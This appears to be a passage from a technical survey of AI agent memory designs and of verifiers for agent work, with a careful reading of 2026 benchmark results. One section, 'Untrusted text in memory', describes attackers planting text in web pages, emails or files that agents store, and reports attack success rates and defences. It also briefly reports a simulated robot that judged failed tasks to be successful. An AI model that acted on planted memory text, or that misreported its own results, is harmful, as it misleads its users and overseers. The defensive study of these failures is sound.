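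MERIT is a preprint by two independent researchers. They tested one reimplementation of their own for each design, rather than products such as Mem0 or Zep. This separates the mechanism from a vendor's tuning, but the results are weak evidence of how any product would score.

### Lessons and skills

A memory can also hold knowledge about how to do things. In Reflexion (2023), the model writes a note about what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the scaffold puts the note into the prompt for the next attempt. Du reports that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without it. The extra attempts may account for part of the gain.

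Voyager, from the same year, plays the game Minecraft and stores skills as programs. The model writes a routine for a task such as crafting a tool. Once the routine passes a check in the game, the scaffold saves it with a description in plain English. For a new task, the agent searches the descriptions and combines the stored routines. According to Du, Voyager found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier Minecraft agents and reached the game's technological milestones 15.3 times faster. Running a saved routine avoids errors from rewriting it, but the routine stops working if the interface it calls changes.

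Recent systems draw lessons from many tasks. ReasoningBank turns both successful and failed attempts into reusable strategies. Agentic Context Engineering, or ACE, maintains a "playbook" of advice. After a task, the system reviews what happened, then makes small changes to the playbook. ACE avoids rewriting the whole playbook because models tend to shorten it and drop the specific advice that made it useful.

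A lesson that worked on one task may mislead the agent on another that looks similar. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five existing memory methods with an agent that had no memory. On difficult programming tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, four of the five methods scored below that agent, though only by one to three percentage points.

BEAM, a method proposed by Xu and colleagues, estimates how likely each memory is to help with the task at hand. It represents the estimate as a Beta(α, β) distribution, whose mean is α/(α + β). Without evidence, α and β are both 1. Suppose each success added one to α and each failure added one to β. A memory that helped on its only trial would then have a mean of 0.67, and one that helped in 97 of 100 trials would have a mean of 0.96 and a much narrower distribution. A raw success rate would rank the first memory higher, at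 100%. BEAM itself trains a small model to predict α and β from the task and the memory together. It then draws a random value from each distribution and retrieves the memories with the highest values, so it occasionally retrieves untested ones. To find out which memory helped, it reruns the task with each one left out in turn.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 53.4% over five benchmarks with BEAM, 49.5% with the best of the other methods, and 48.2% without memory. When Xu and colleagues replaced the estimates with similarity alone, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. But BEAM makes several attempts at each task to form its memories, so extra computation may explain part of its lead.

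### How much to bring back

A team with hundreds of stored lessons has to decide how many to show the agent. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) reports what IBM learned from building and deploying such a memory. The researchers were evaluating their own product. Their main test was AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated applications such as email, payment and shopping.

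The agent first attempts a set of training tasks, and after each attempt the model writes one to three short lessons. Whether a lesson counts as coming from a success or a failure depends on the benchmark's result, not the model's own assessment. The system then merges lessons that give the same advice into guidelines and records how many lessons each guideline combines. For DeepSeek-V3.2, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines, including 144 that were each based on a single lesson.

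The table shows the percentage of test tasks that agents completed with no memory, with all their guidelines, and with the best amount the researchers tried. The test has 168 tasks, but the figures for Gemma-4-31B cover only 164.

| Model | No memory | All guidelines | Best amount tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% (207) | All |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% (72) | No difference |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% (191) | All |
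| Gemma-4-31B | 63.4% | 64.6% (87) | All |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% (199) | 55.4% (about 29) |

DeepSeek-V3.2 kept improving as its guidelines increased from 12 to 19, 47 and 191. The set of 12 was a summary that a model wrote when asked for a few highly relevant rules. It read well but raised the score by only 2.9 points, while the full set raised it by 9.5. Most of the value therefore came from specific lessons that a summariser would discard. The weakest model, gpt-oss-120b, did best with about 29 guidelines, which combined a core that many lessons supported with a few from tasks similar to the current one.

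Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the right amount of memory depends on the model, not the memory. Their experiment can't quite establish this, because each model wrote its own lessons. The weak model may have gained less from the full set because it read long instructions poorly or because its lessons were worse. Giving both models the same guidelines would separate the two explanations. The weak model's advantage from selection is also only seven tasks, and the researchers treat differences below about five as noise. In repeated runs of the same DeepSeek configuration, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome, though the total hardly changed. The researchers also compared the amounts on the test tasks, which favours whichever amount scored well by chance. The finding for strong models has more support. In a separate IBM agent, GLM-5.3-Flash rose from 87.8% to 93.2% with all 164 of its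 guidelines but only to 88.4% with a selection of 29, averaged over two runs each.

Support from many lessons doesn't make a guideline correct. One widely supported guideline was to keep requesting pages of results until a page came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it mistook the first page for the last and stopped. The researchers had to rewrite the guideline by hand.

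They also ran ACE on the same tasks. With DeepSeek-V3.2, ACE reached 80.4% and IBM's system 89.3%, but this gap is misleading because the two agents used different prompts and scored 72.0% and 79.8% without memory. Memory added 8.4 points for ACE and 9.5 for IBM's system. The clearer difference was in token use, with ACE using 634,000 tokens per task and IBM's system 263,000. Teams on a budget could use only IBM's 47 best-supported guidelines, which raised DeepSeek's score by 5.9 points and used 27% more tokens than running without memory. The full set raised it by 9.5 points and used 78% more.

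### What current assistants and coding agents do

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of its developer documentation, describes memory as a directory of ordinary files, such as the file of refund policies in one of its examples. The model can view, create, edit, rename and delete files, and the developer's application carries out each command. An automatic instruction tells the model to check the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context window could be reset at any moment. If a file recorded the lamp agreement, the model could replace "$40" with "$55" in a single edit, much as a fact store would. The edit fails if the old text isn't in the file exactly as given or appears more than once, so the model usually has to read the file first.

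Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores the user's instructions separately from the model's notes. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, users write standing instructions in a file named CLAUDE.md, while the model saves its own notes on build commands, debugging and preferences. Each session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the model's index file, whichever is less, and the model opens more detailed notes when it needs them. The model isn't forced to follow any of this text, and if two rules conflict, it may follow either one. Anthropic therefore advises users who must block an action to use a program that runs whatever the model decides. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has a memory, which users have to switch on. OpenAI's *Memories* similarly advises them to put rules that must always apply in a file named AGENTS.md or in the project's documentation.

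ChatGPT's memory has moved from single notes towards a text that a background process keeps rewriting. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that the 2024 version saved details mainly when users asked it to, and that many of those details went out of date. In 2025 OpenAI added a process that draws on past chats, and in 2026 it based the whole memory system on an improved version. After a trip, for example, the process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* relays OpenAI's own figures, in which factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and accuracy over time from 52.2% to 75.1%. Outsiders have not confirmed these figures, which cover answers in a chat, not actions like MERIT's refunds.

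Anthropic offers a similar clean-up, as a research preview, for agents that run on its servers. As Anthropic's *Dreams* explains, the model reads the existing memory and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new version that merges duplicates and replaces contradicted entries with the latest value. The original stays unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and reject the new one. For the same agents, Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which session produced each memory, and a way to restore earlier versions. With such a log, the shop could trace the $55 to the conversation of 9 June.

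Removing a fact can take more work than changing it. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that the same information may be stored in the memory summary, saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps, and that they have to delete it from each place.

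## Keeping the memory accurate as it grows

A growing memory may contain entries that are wrong or out of date. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) study what they call memory-induced degradation, in which an agent with a memory fails a task it would have solved without one.

Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on the information that agents retain, and found that the works focus more on accumulating and retrieving this information than on correcting or removing it.

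### How entries go wrong

The coding agent crashed the build by raising the number of database connections. Suppose it saves the lesson "never raise the number of connections". The build crashed because the test server allowed only 20 connections, and a month later the team replaces that server. More connections would now fix the nightly import, but the agent keeps rejecting the idea because it didn't record why the build crashed.

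The model that writes a lesson often has to guess why the run succeeded or failed. As Lee and colleagues point out, the record of a run contains many actions but only one label, success or failure, and the label doesn't show which action was responsible. In an example from ALFWorld, a simulated household, a memory method called ExpeL had stored the rule that a lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp, even though the run the rule came from contradicted it. The agent saw only the rule, followed it, and failed a task it could solve without memory.

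A correct lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies when a model rewrites it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, found that overgeneralised lessons misled agents in ALFWorld because the task of moving an object looked like the task of cleaning an object before moving it. Even one bad entry can hurt performance. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, one stored routine led the agent to click through page after page of results instead of buying the product, and deleting that routine raised the success rate. Tests of recall may not reveal such damage. Ding and colleagues note that a summary can lose an exact identifier or date and still score well on them.

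Some records are false from the start. Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026, *From Language to Action*) built a simulated household robot that ends each task by saving a report, including the model's judgment of whether it succeeded. The model sometimes judged a failed task successful, and the saving step doesn't check the report against the state of the room. Other records are true when saved but become false later, like the $40 refund for the lamp.

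### What repeated rewriting does

Many memory systems consolidate their lessons after every task by having a language model rewrite them to take account of the latest experience. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this process itself does damage. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave the model the correct solutions to write lessons from, and then had it attempt the same puzzles with those lessons in its context window.

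When GPT-5.4 consolidated all 19 solutions in one pass, it still solved at least 18 puzzles. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, it solved only 10 by the tenth round. Both methods used the same solutions, so the drop came from the way the model processed them. The paper's abstract gives GPT-5.4's failure rate as 54%, but this looks like a slip, because the body gives 54% as the accuracy and 46% as the failure rate.

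Zhang and colleagues later repeated the experiment ten times. One-pass consolidation averaged 70.0% and streamed consolidation 55.8%, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points. Streaming was still worse, but the one-pass agent now fell well short of 100% too. The original 19 puzzles were probably ones GPT-5.4 had happened to solve. A wider set of 33 puzzles supports this. The researchers chose puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory in at least half of ten runs, and it averaged 58.5% on them. If the 19 puzzles were among the 33 and GPT-5.4 could solve them every time, its average would have been at least 79%. The fall from 100% to 54% therefore exaggerates the damage, and the results for the 33 puzzles are a better guide.

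| GPT-5.4 on 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average success | Puzzles solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Lessons after the first round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Lessons after the tenth round | 38.5% | 20 |

The researchers selected the puzzles by their results without memory, which guaranteed the top row's count of 33 and makes that row look somewhat better than it should. This selection can't explain the drop from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first and tenth rounds, which is about three times the standard deviation of either figure.

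The first round also changed results on individual puzzles more than the three-point drop in average success suggests. Without memory, GPT-5.4 solved each of the 33 puzzles on some runs and failed it on others. With the lessons, it never solved 11 of the puzzles and solved the other 22 in about 83% of runs. It had become more consistent, partly by failing the same puzzles every time. A team that measured only average success would have thought the drop was harmless.

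The pattern also appeared outside the puzzles. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simulated school experiments, the memory helped until about the 20th step and then became less useful through the 100th. In some cases, agents with the memory did worse than the agent without it. In WebShop, an agent succeeded on 64% of tasks with a memory built from 8 examples, but on only 20% with one built from 128, the same as with no memory.

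Context length doesn't cause the loss, since adding irrelevant puzzles until the prompt reached about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. The wording of the prompt explains part of it. An automatic prompt optimiser raised the accuracy of an agent with a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the optimised prompt included an instruction to treat the stored strategy as a tentative hint and rely first on the puzzle's own examples.

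### Newer models that manage their own memory

A better model might avoid these errors if it controlled its own memory. Zhang and colleagues gave four newer models a general-purpose coding agent and the maximum reasoning budget, and let them freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. The table shows the share of 50 puzzles that each model solved.

| Model | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
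|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its no-memory level, GLM 5.2 ended at that level, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below it. The paper's summary of these results is therefore wrong to say that every model fell to its no-memory level or below.

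Eight points is only four of the 50 puzzles, and the researchers don't report repeated runs for this test. Comparing the final score with the best one also exaggerates the decline, because the highest of several noisy measurements is usually partly luck. The same problem affects their comparison of seven published memory systems, including Mem0, Letta and ACE. Each one declined from its peak in at least one setting, but a peak can never be lower than the final score, so chance alone would produce some declines. The falls of 11 puzzles for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain by chance. More capable models may still damage their notes, but the evidence doesn't show that they always end up worse than with no notes.

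### How often the memory is to blame

An agent can fail a task it once solved for reasons unrelated to its memory. To separate the causes, Lee and colleagues collected 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs without memory. The failures occurred with five memory methods, including their own. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a run without memory, found the first point where they diverged, and classified the cause.

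The model that reviewed the failures traced 184 of them, or 52%, to a memory item that the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 70 cases. In 41 it was valid but didn't apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better item. The other 171 failures showed no link to the memory. These are one model's judgements, and a transcript may not always show the true cause.

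Lee and colleagues also replaced the average score, which can hide such failures, with two rates. Let B be the outcome of most of the three runs without memory, and M the outcome of a run with memory, where 1 is success and 0 is failure:

Gain = P(M = 1 | B = 0) and Regression = P(M = 0 | B = 1).

Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent now solves, and Regression is the share of previously solved tasks that it now fails. Both need to be compared with a control, because an agent's results vary from run to run. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed on 9.7% of the tasks it had mostly solved before. Suppose an agent with a new memory fails on 12 of 100 tasks that it used to solve. A rerun without memory would produce about 10 failures, give or take 3, so the result is not evidence that the memory did harm.

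The existing methods had Regression rates similar to or higher than the rerun's, but their Gain was 7 to 14 percentage points higher, so overall they still did more good than harm.

### Facts that change

Outdated facts give the clearest case of a memory that is worse than none. MERIT had already shown that agents often act on an old value when retrieval returns both the old and the new one. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, work out when this cancels the benefit of having a memory. Let ξ be the probability that the scaffold retrieves an outdated value, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the improvement in success that the memory's current entries bring. The agent does worse than it would with no memory if

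ξη > b.

If the scaffold retrieves an outdated value for half of all requests and the agent uses that value half of the time, the memory's other entries have to raise the success rate by more than 25 percentage points to make up for the resulting errors.

In the main experiment, simulated agents had to choose the right tool for each type of task. Partway through, the right tools changed without notice. After the change, an agent that kept all its old records of which tools had worked succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent without memory. TEPA, which withdraws records that new evidence contradicts, succeeded on 95.0%. A version that processed real data files gave almost the same results (20.3%, 29.8% and 95.0%).

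In both experiments, a fixed program chose the actions instead of a language model. The results therefore show what happens if an agent keeps trusting an outdated entry, but not how often a real model would do so. A model that saw a tool fail five times might try another one on its own.

TEPA files each entry under a key, such as the type of task, and counts how often later evidence supports the entry (s) or contradicts it (f). It estimates the entry's chance of still being valid as

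q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

and withdraws the entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. By itself, this rule would respond slowly. An entry with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions before q fell below 0.3. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry when its success rate over recent observations, of which there must be at least three, falls below 0.34. Two contradictions in the last three observations would be enough. Withdrawn entries go into an archive, where people can examine them, and TEPA can restore an entry if the facts change back.

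In the tool experiment, overwriting the old value did no better than keeping everything. The overwriting agent saved only successful attempts, and it had none to save while it followed the outdated entry. Real agents could have the same problem if they store only what worked. Overwriting is enough when someone states the new fact directly. In a test with the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the system read a stream of updated facts and then answered questions, overwriting and TEPA both scored 89.0%, while keeping everything scored 58.3%.

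TEPA's other results are more modest. In a simulation of changing user preferences, it averaged 91.0%, statistically indistinguishable from the agent without memory, so it prevented harm but gave no measurable benefit. On questions that required combining several facts, it scored 4%. It also depends on recognising when two entries concern the same thing, which is easy for a delivery address but hard for a loosely worded lesson.

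### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a bad entry may not remove its influence. Suppose the coding agent follows its rule against more connections by splitting the import into small jobs, which is slow but works. Its logs fill up with these successful runs. Somebody then deletes the rule. The next time a model consolidates the logs, it writes a new rule to the same effect, because the logs show that small jobs have always worked. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction.

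Wang and colleagues' direct evidence for the cycle is weak. They labelled a stored lesson as suspect if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of the six settings, lessons derived from runs that had used a suspect lesson were more often suspect themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But difficult tasks could produce the same pattern without any errors being copied from one lesson to the next, because they would lower the success rates used to judge both lessons. The researchers accept that their audit can't establish a cause.

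They have better evidence that lessons are sometimes not worth storing. Their main experiment covered three simulated environments and three models, with ten rounds of learning followed by tests on new tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations, agents without memory succeeded on 40.6% of tasks, agents that stored lessons on 49.0%, and agents that stored records of past runs on 53.5%. Adding lessons to the records lowered the average to 49.3%. Despite the paper's title, all three kinds of memory beat having none on average. There were severe exceptions, though. With the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, the lesson-based method ExpeL lowered the success rate on ALFWorld tasks from 29.3% to 7.2%.

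Wang and colleagues propose storing records of past runs without the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, their system retrieves a few similar runs. It either shows them to the agent directly or has the model write temporary guidance from them, depending on which worked on similar tasks before. After the task, it stores the new run and discards any guidance. This design averaged 59.9% and needed slightly fewer model calls per task than the other three kinds of memory.

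To isolate the effect of discarding, they compared it with a version that stored the same kind of guidance for later use.

| Model and environment | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Discarding helped in all four cases, and much more with the weaker model. It doesn't fully stop the cycle, because bad guidance can still affect the runs that the system stores.

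Screening lessons before storing them had mixed results. In WebShop, the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Next with a lesson store rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 assessed each new lesson first. But permanently adding the approved lessons to the system that normally discards its guidance lowered that system's success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%, so a lesson can pass a reasonable review and still be wrong for the next task.

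In another test, the researchers gave the same model deliberately incorrect rules for 30 AppWorld tasks. It succeeded on 20% of them, compared with 23% without rules and 40% with correct rules. With incorrect rules it completed only one task fewer than with no rules, so the main harm was losing the benefit of correct ones.

### Keeping the records and consolidating less often

The best-supported remedy is to keep the episodic records, the unedited accounts of past tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested this on new puzzles from the same families as the ones in memory. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of them without memory and 76.6% with the original solutions in its context window. The table shows the results when the model instead turned 400 examples into lessons, one at a time, under different restrictions.

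| What the system kept | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Lessons that the model rewrote after each example | 43.2% |
| Lessons that it could only add to | 50.0% |
| Lessons that it could add or delete but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Separate lessons, written without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The original solutions | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting existing entries is the most damaging single step, but the table gives only weak support for that ranking. Banning rewriting and deletion together added 6.8 points, no more than the standard deviation of the rewriting result across ten runs. Hiding the earlier lessons added another 20. The larger differences suggest that old lessons bias new ones and that deleting entries is safer than editing them. Hiding the old lessons isn't practical for long, because the model can't avoid duplicating lessons it can't see. When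 it processed eight examples at a time, the store grew to almost five times as many entries and eventually overflowed the context window.

Consolidating less often also helps. After 400 examples, accuracy with the model's lessons was 43.2% when it had updated them after every example and 59.0% when it had updated them in batches of 32. Larger batches give the model more evidence about which examples belong together, and batches of 32 reduce the number of rewrites from 400 to 13. Grouping similar tasks helps too, since the memory deteriorated faster when the researchers mixed different kinds of task in one update. IBM's guidelines also came from a batch consolidation, after a fixed set of training tasks. ChatGPT's memory and Anthropic's Dreams both rewrite an existing memory, but Zhang and colleagues tested neither.

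Another option is to let the agent decide what to keep. When GPT-5.4 could retain examples, delete them or consolidate them into lessons, it quickly filled the space for original examples and wrote few lessons. According to the paper's abstract, such agents were twice as accurate as those that had to consolidate every time. The gain seems to come from the examples, because an agent that used only its lessons did no better than one without memory, and an agent that could keep and delete examples but not write lessons did as well as one that could do all three. In a separate ten-run comparison, letting the agent choose raised the score by six points when memory was updated after every example, but lowered it by eight points when memory was updated after every batch of eight examples.

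Original records accumulate without limit, which is also the main drawback of full replay, and the agent has to work out the general point each time. Lessons sometimes work better than records. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in AppWorld, ACE's playbook reached 74%, compared with 70% for the best set of records and 68% without memory. But in ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 91% with all its records, 75% with ACE and 52% without memory.

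In WikiTrace, the system that Lee and colleagues built, a model writes up to three short lessons after each run, along with a summary of why the run succeeded or failed. Each lesson links to the summary and to the full record of the run. At the start of a new task, the agent sees all the lessons. It is instructed to open the linked record when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, or when an action fails. In the lamp example, the agent could have opened the record of the earlier run and seen that the rule was wrong.

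On eight sets of tasks with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent averaged 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% with the links. Most of the improvement came from the lessons, but adding the links reduced regression from 6.5% to 4.5%, compared with 9.7% for a rerun without memory. The links also reduced the number of failures that the judging model blamed on a wrong or inapplicable lesson from 26 to 13. The agent used the links more often on hard text-world tasks, opening past records in 44% of runs, compared with 22% on easy ones. The researchers built the memory once and then froze it, so they didn't test whether the links keep working as the memory grows over hundreds of updates.

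### Testing the memory against no memory

None of these remedies guarantees that a particular memory helps, so a team should keep comparing the agent with and without memory as entries accumulate. It should also run the agent without memory more than once, to learn how many previously solved tasks the agent fails by chance.

Saving dated copies of the memory makes these tests more useful, because a team can go back to an earlier copy that worked better. GLM 5.2 solved 44% of its puzzles with the notes it had after 64 steps, but 22% with the notes it had after 400. The team would need to confirm its choice on separate tasks, because the copy that scores best out of many will look better than it is. If the memory as a whole does harm, the team can remove entries one at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did with the WebShop routine, and see whether the failures stop.

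### Untrusted text in memory

Agents read web pages, emails and files that strangers can write, and may store text from them in memory. An attacker can use this to influence a session long after the agent read the text, when nobody is looking at its source. Defences often make the memory less useful. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report that, without any defence, GPT-5.4 with a retrieval memory scored 99% on ordinary tasks, but 20% of attacks succeeded. Two restrictive defences stopped every attack tested but cut the score to 67%. PerMIT, the researchers' own system, hides outside text from the agent until a user or a model approves the exact wording. When GPT-5.4 approved its own requests, no attack succeeded and the score was 83%. An existing defence, in which a language model audits the memory, did better with GPT-5.4, scoring 92% with no successful attacks, but it let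 5% of attacks through with another model, GLM-5. PerMIT's formal guarantees cover where a text came from and who authorised its use, but not whether it is true. A user can still approve a false statement, which the agent will then treat as trusted.

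## Choosing a verifier: programs, proofs and other models

A verifier can accept wrong work (a false pass) or reject correct work (a false alarm). The risk of each depends largely on what the verdict is based on. A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic, while a language model that reviews a proof relies on patterns it learned in training. The table ranks the common kinds of verifier from the firmest basis to the weakest.

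| Verifier | What backs its verdict | What a pass leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | Rules of logic, applied to every step | Whether the formal statement says what people meant | Translating the statement and proof into a formal language |
| Plan checker | A formal description of each action's conditions and effects | Whether the description matches the world | Writing the description |
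| Test suite | The program's behaviour on chosen inputs | Its behaviour on all other inputs | Working out the expected outputs |
| Recalculation engine | A second calculation from the same data | Whether the data and formulas are the right ones | Little, once the data are in a structured form |
| Simulator | Behaviour in an imitation of the real environment | Differences between the imitation and the real thing | Building and updating the imitation |
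| Trained judge model | Patterns learned from labelled examples | Anything the judge misreads | At least one model call per check |
| The same model's second look | The weights that produced the work | Errors the model can't recognise | At least one more model call |

A plan checker starts from a description of the initial situation and goes through the plan one action at a time. In a delivery plan, it might allow "unload the parcel" only if the parcel is on the truck and the truck is at the depot. It updates the situation after each action, then checks whether the final situation meets the goal. This check is exact for the world as described, but if the description omits that the depot closes at six, the checker will accept a delivery at seven.

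A test suite runs the real program, but only on some inputs. A test of the coding agent's date function might supply "03/04/2026" and expect 3 April. The function could pass and still fail on 29 February. Similarly, a recalculation engine can add up the amounts in an agent's expense report again, which catches a wrong total but not a missing invoice.

Simulators can produce false alarms as well as false passes. If the test server allows only 20 database connections and the production server allows 200, the coding agent's fix for the nightly import might crash in testing but work in production.

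Judge models can assess qualities that no program can test, such as whether a reply to a customer is polite and complete. These models learn from labelled examples, so they may misjudge work unlike those examples. When a model reviews its own work, one misunderstanding can affect both the work and the review.

### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two factors of 8,633 takes a search, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Delivery plans and formal proofs can also be hard to find, but a proposed one contains everything needed to check it.

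This advantage shrinks or disappears when the claim covers every possible case. It is easy to check that a delivery route visits all its stops, but much harder to check that no shorter route exists. Similarly, no number of failed attacks can prove that a program has no security holes, because a single successful attack would disprove it and someone might still find one.

Tests can also be hard to write because somebody has to work out the right outputs. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, point out that in programming contests this is often as hard as solving the problem. They instead compare candidate programs with each other. A model writes 64 programs, and the system runs them all on the same inputs. For each input, every program that gave the most common output gets a vote, and the program with the most votes overall wins. If 40 programs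 print 7 and 24 print 9, each of the 40 gets a vote. If all 64 print 7, they all get a vote, so that input doesn't help choose between them.

Random inputs rarely reveal a difference between candidate programs. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, 16 inputs from the official tests led to much better choices than 64 random ones. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a model to find inputs that do reveal a difference. It receives two candidate programs, runs them, and writes code that generates an input. The training reward is 1 if the two programs give different outputs, 0 if they agree, and −1 if the input breaks the problem's rules. Selecting programs with the model's inputs raised accuracy by up to 10 to 15 percentage points. On the Olympiad problems, these inputs worked better than the official ones for this kind of vote. But the vote measures agreement, so it selects a wrong program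 if most of the candidates share a mistake.

Ordinary written proofs are slow to check because the reader has to reconstruct what the author left out. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, a mathematician imagines receiving a proof from a stranger and needing hours to study every line before knowing whether it is right. AI-written proofs have the same problem. The First Proof challenge of February 2026 consisted of ten unpublished research problems, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

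### A model's second look at its own work

The simplest check is to ask the model to review its own answer. Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). According to *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), they found that models can't reliably correct their reasoning without an oracle, an outside source that tells them whether an answer is right. Without one, a model may change answers that were already right, because it can't limit its retries to the wrong ones.

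That result predates today's reasoning models, which often check and revise their work before giving an answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this ability by inserting errors into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. It found that models could recover, including some without special training in reasoning. But recovering from an inserted error may be easier than finding one's own, because the model had assigned a high probability to its own error when generating it.

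Li separated self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, locating the faulty step, and correcting it. Three models attempted 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and then reviewed their wrong answers. The last column of the table, calculated from Li's counts, gives the share of right answers that a model could change to wrong ones on review before the new errors equalled the corrections.

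| Model | Accuracy | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Right answers it could afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 | 45 of 168 | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 | 43 of 148 | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 1.1% |

An accurate model can gain little from reviewing its answers, and it has many right ones that it could make wrong. DeepSeek-Chat would lose accuracy if it changed just six of its 470 right answers to wrong ones. Li had the models review only wrong answers, so the study didn't measure how often they would do this. With no right answers in the test, the detection figures may also overstate GPT-3.5's ability to find errors, since a model that called every answer wrong would detect every error.

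Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its errors when asked for a verdict, but corrected 29% when asked to check and fix its solution. It may have corrected some of them simply by solving the problem again. With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, it corrected 61% of its errors and GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its own.

When the models located the faulty step themselves and used that location as a hint, GPT-3.5's correction rate fell from 27% to 15% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 29% to 13%. Li writes in the abstract that hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight errors with hints and five without. Because the models' hints could be wrong, the experiment can't show whether an accurate location would help.

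Li also reports a paradox: the strongest model, DeepSeek-Chat, corrects the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that strong models make deeper mistakes, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek-Chat's correction rate of 17% comes from only 30 errors, and its confidence interval of 6% to 35% includes the rates of both other models. The models also classified their own errors as calculation, logic or misunderstanding. DeepSeek-Chat's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% can't all be shares of 30 errors, so the classification apparently left some out.

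None of these three is a current reasoning model, but First Proof offers some evidence about newer ones. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, the organisers found that systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two proofs held up under expert review. OpenAI tried an unreleased model on the same problems. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after hearing from experts, the company considered at least five of its proofs likely to be correct, but another it had been confident in was wrong. Models can catch some errors while they work, but their confidence in a finished proof is still poor evidence that it is correct.

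A team that has a model review an answer can at least ask for a verdict separately from a new answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), the prompt tells the critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, to report only specific mistakes, and not to write a new answer. The team can then count how often the critic reports mistakes in answers that the team knows are right.

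### Judging code by reading it or by running it

A separate judge model avoids some of the problems of self-review, but its accuracy depends on the evidence it is given. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to decide whether programs were insecure. It was right 61% of the time when it read the source code and 88% of the time when it read a trace, a record of what happened when the program ran. Judging source code requires considering many possible runs, while a trace shows just one. Judging traces was also cheaper.

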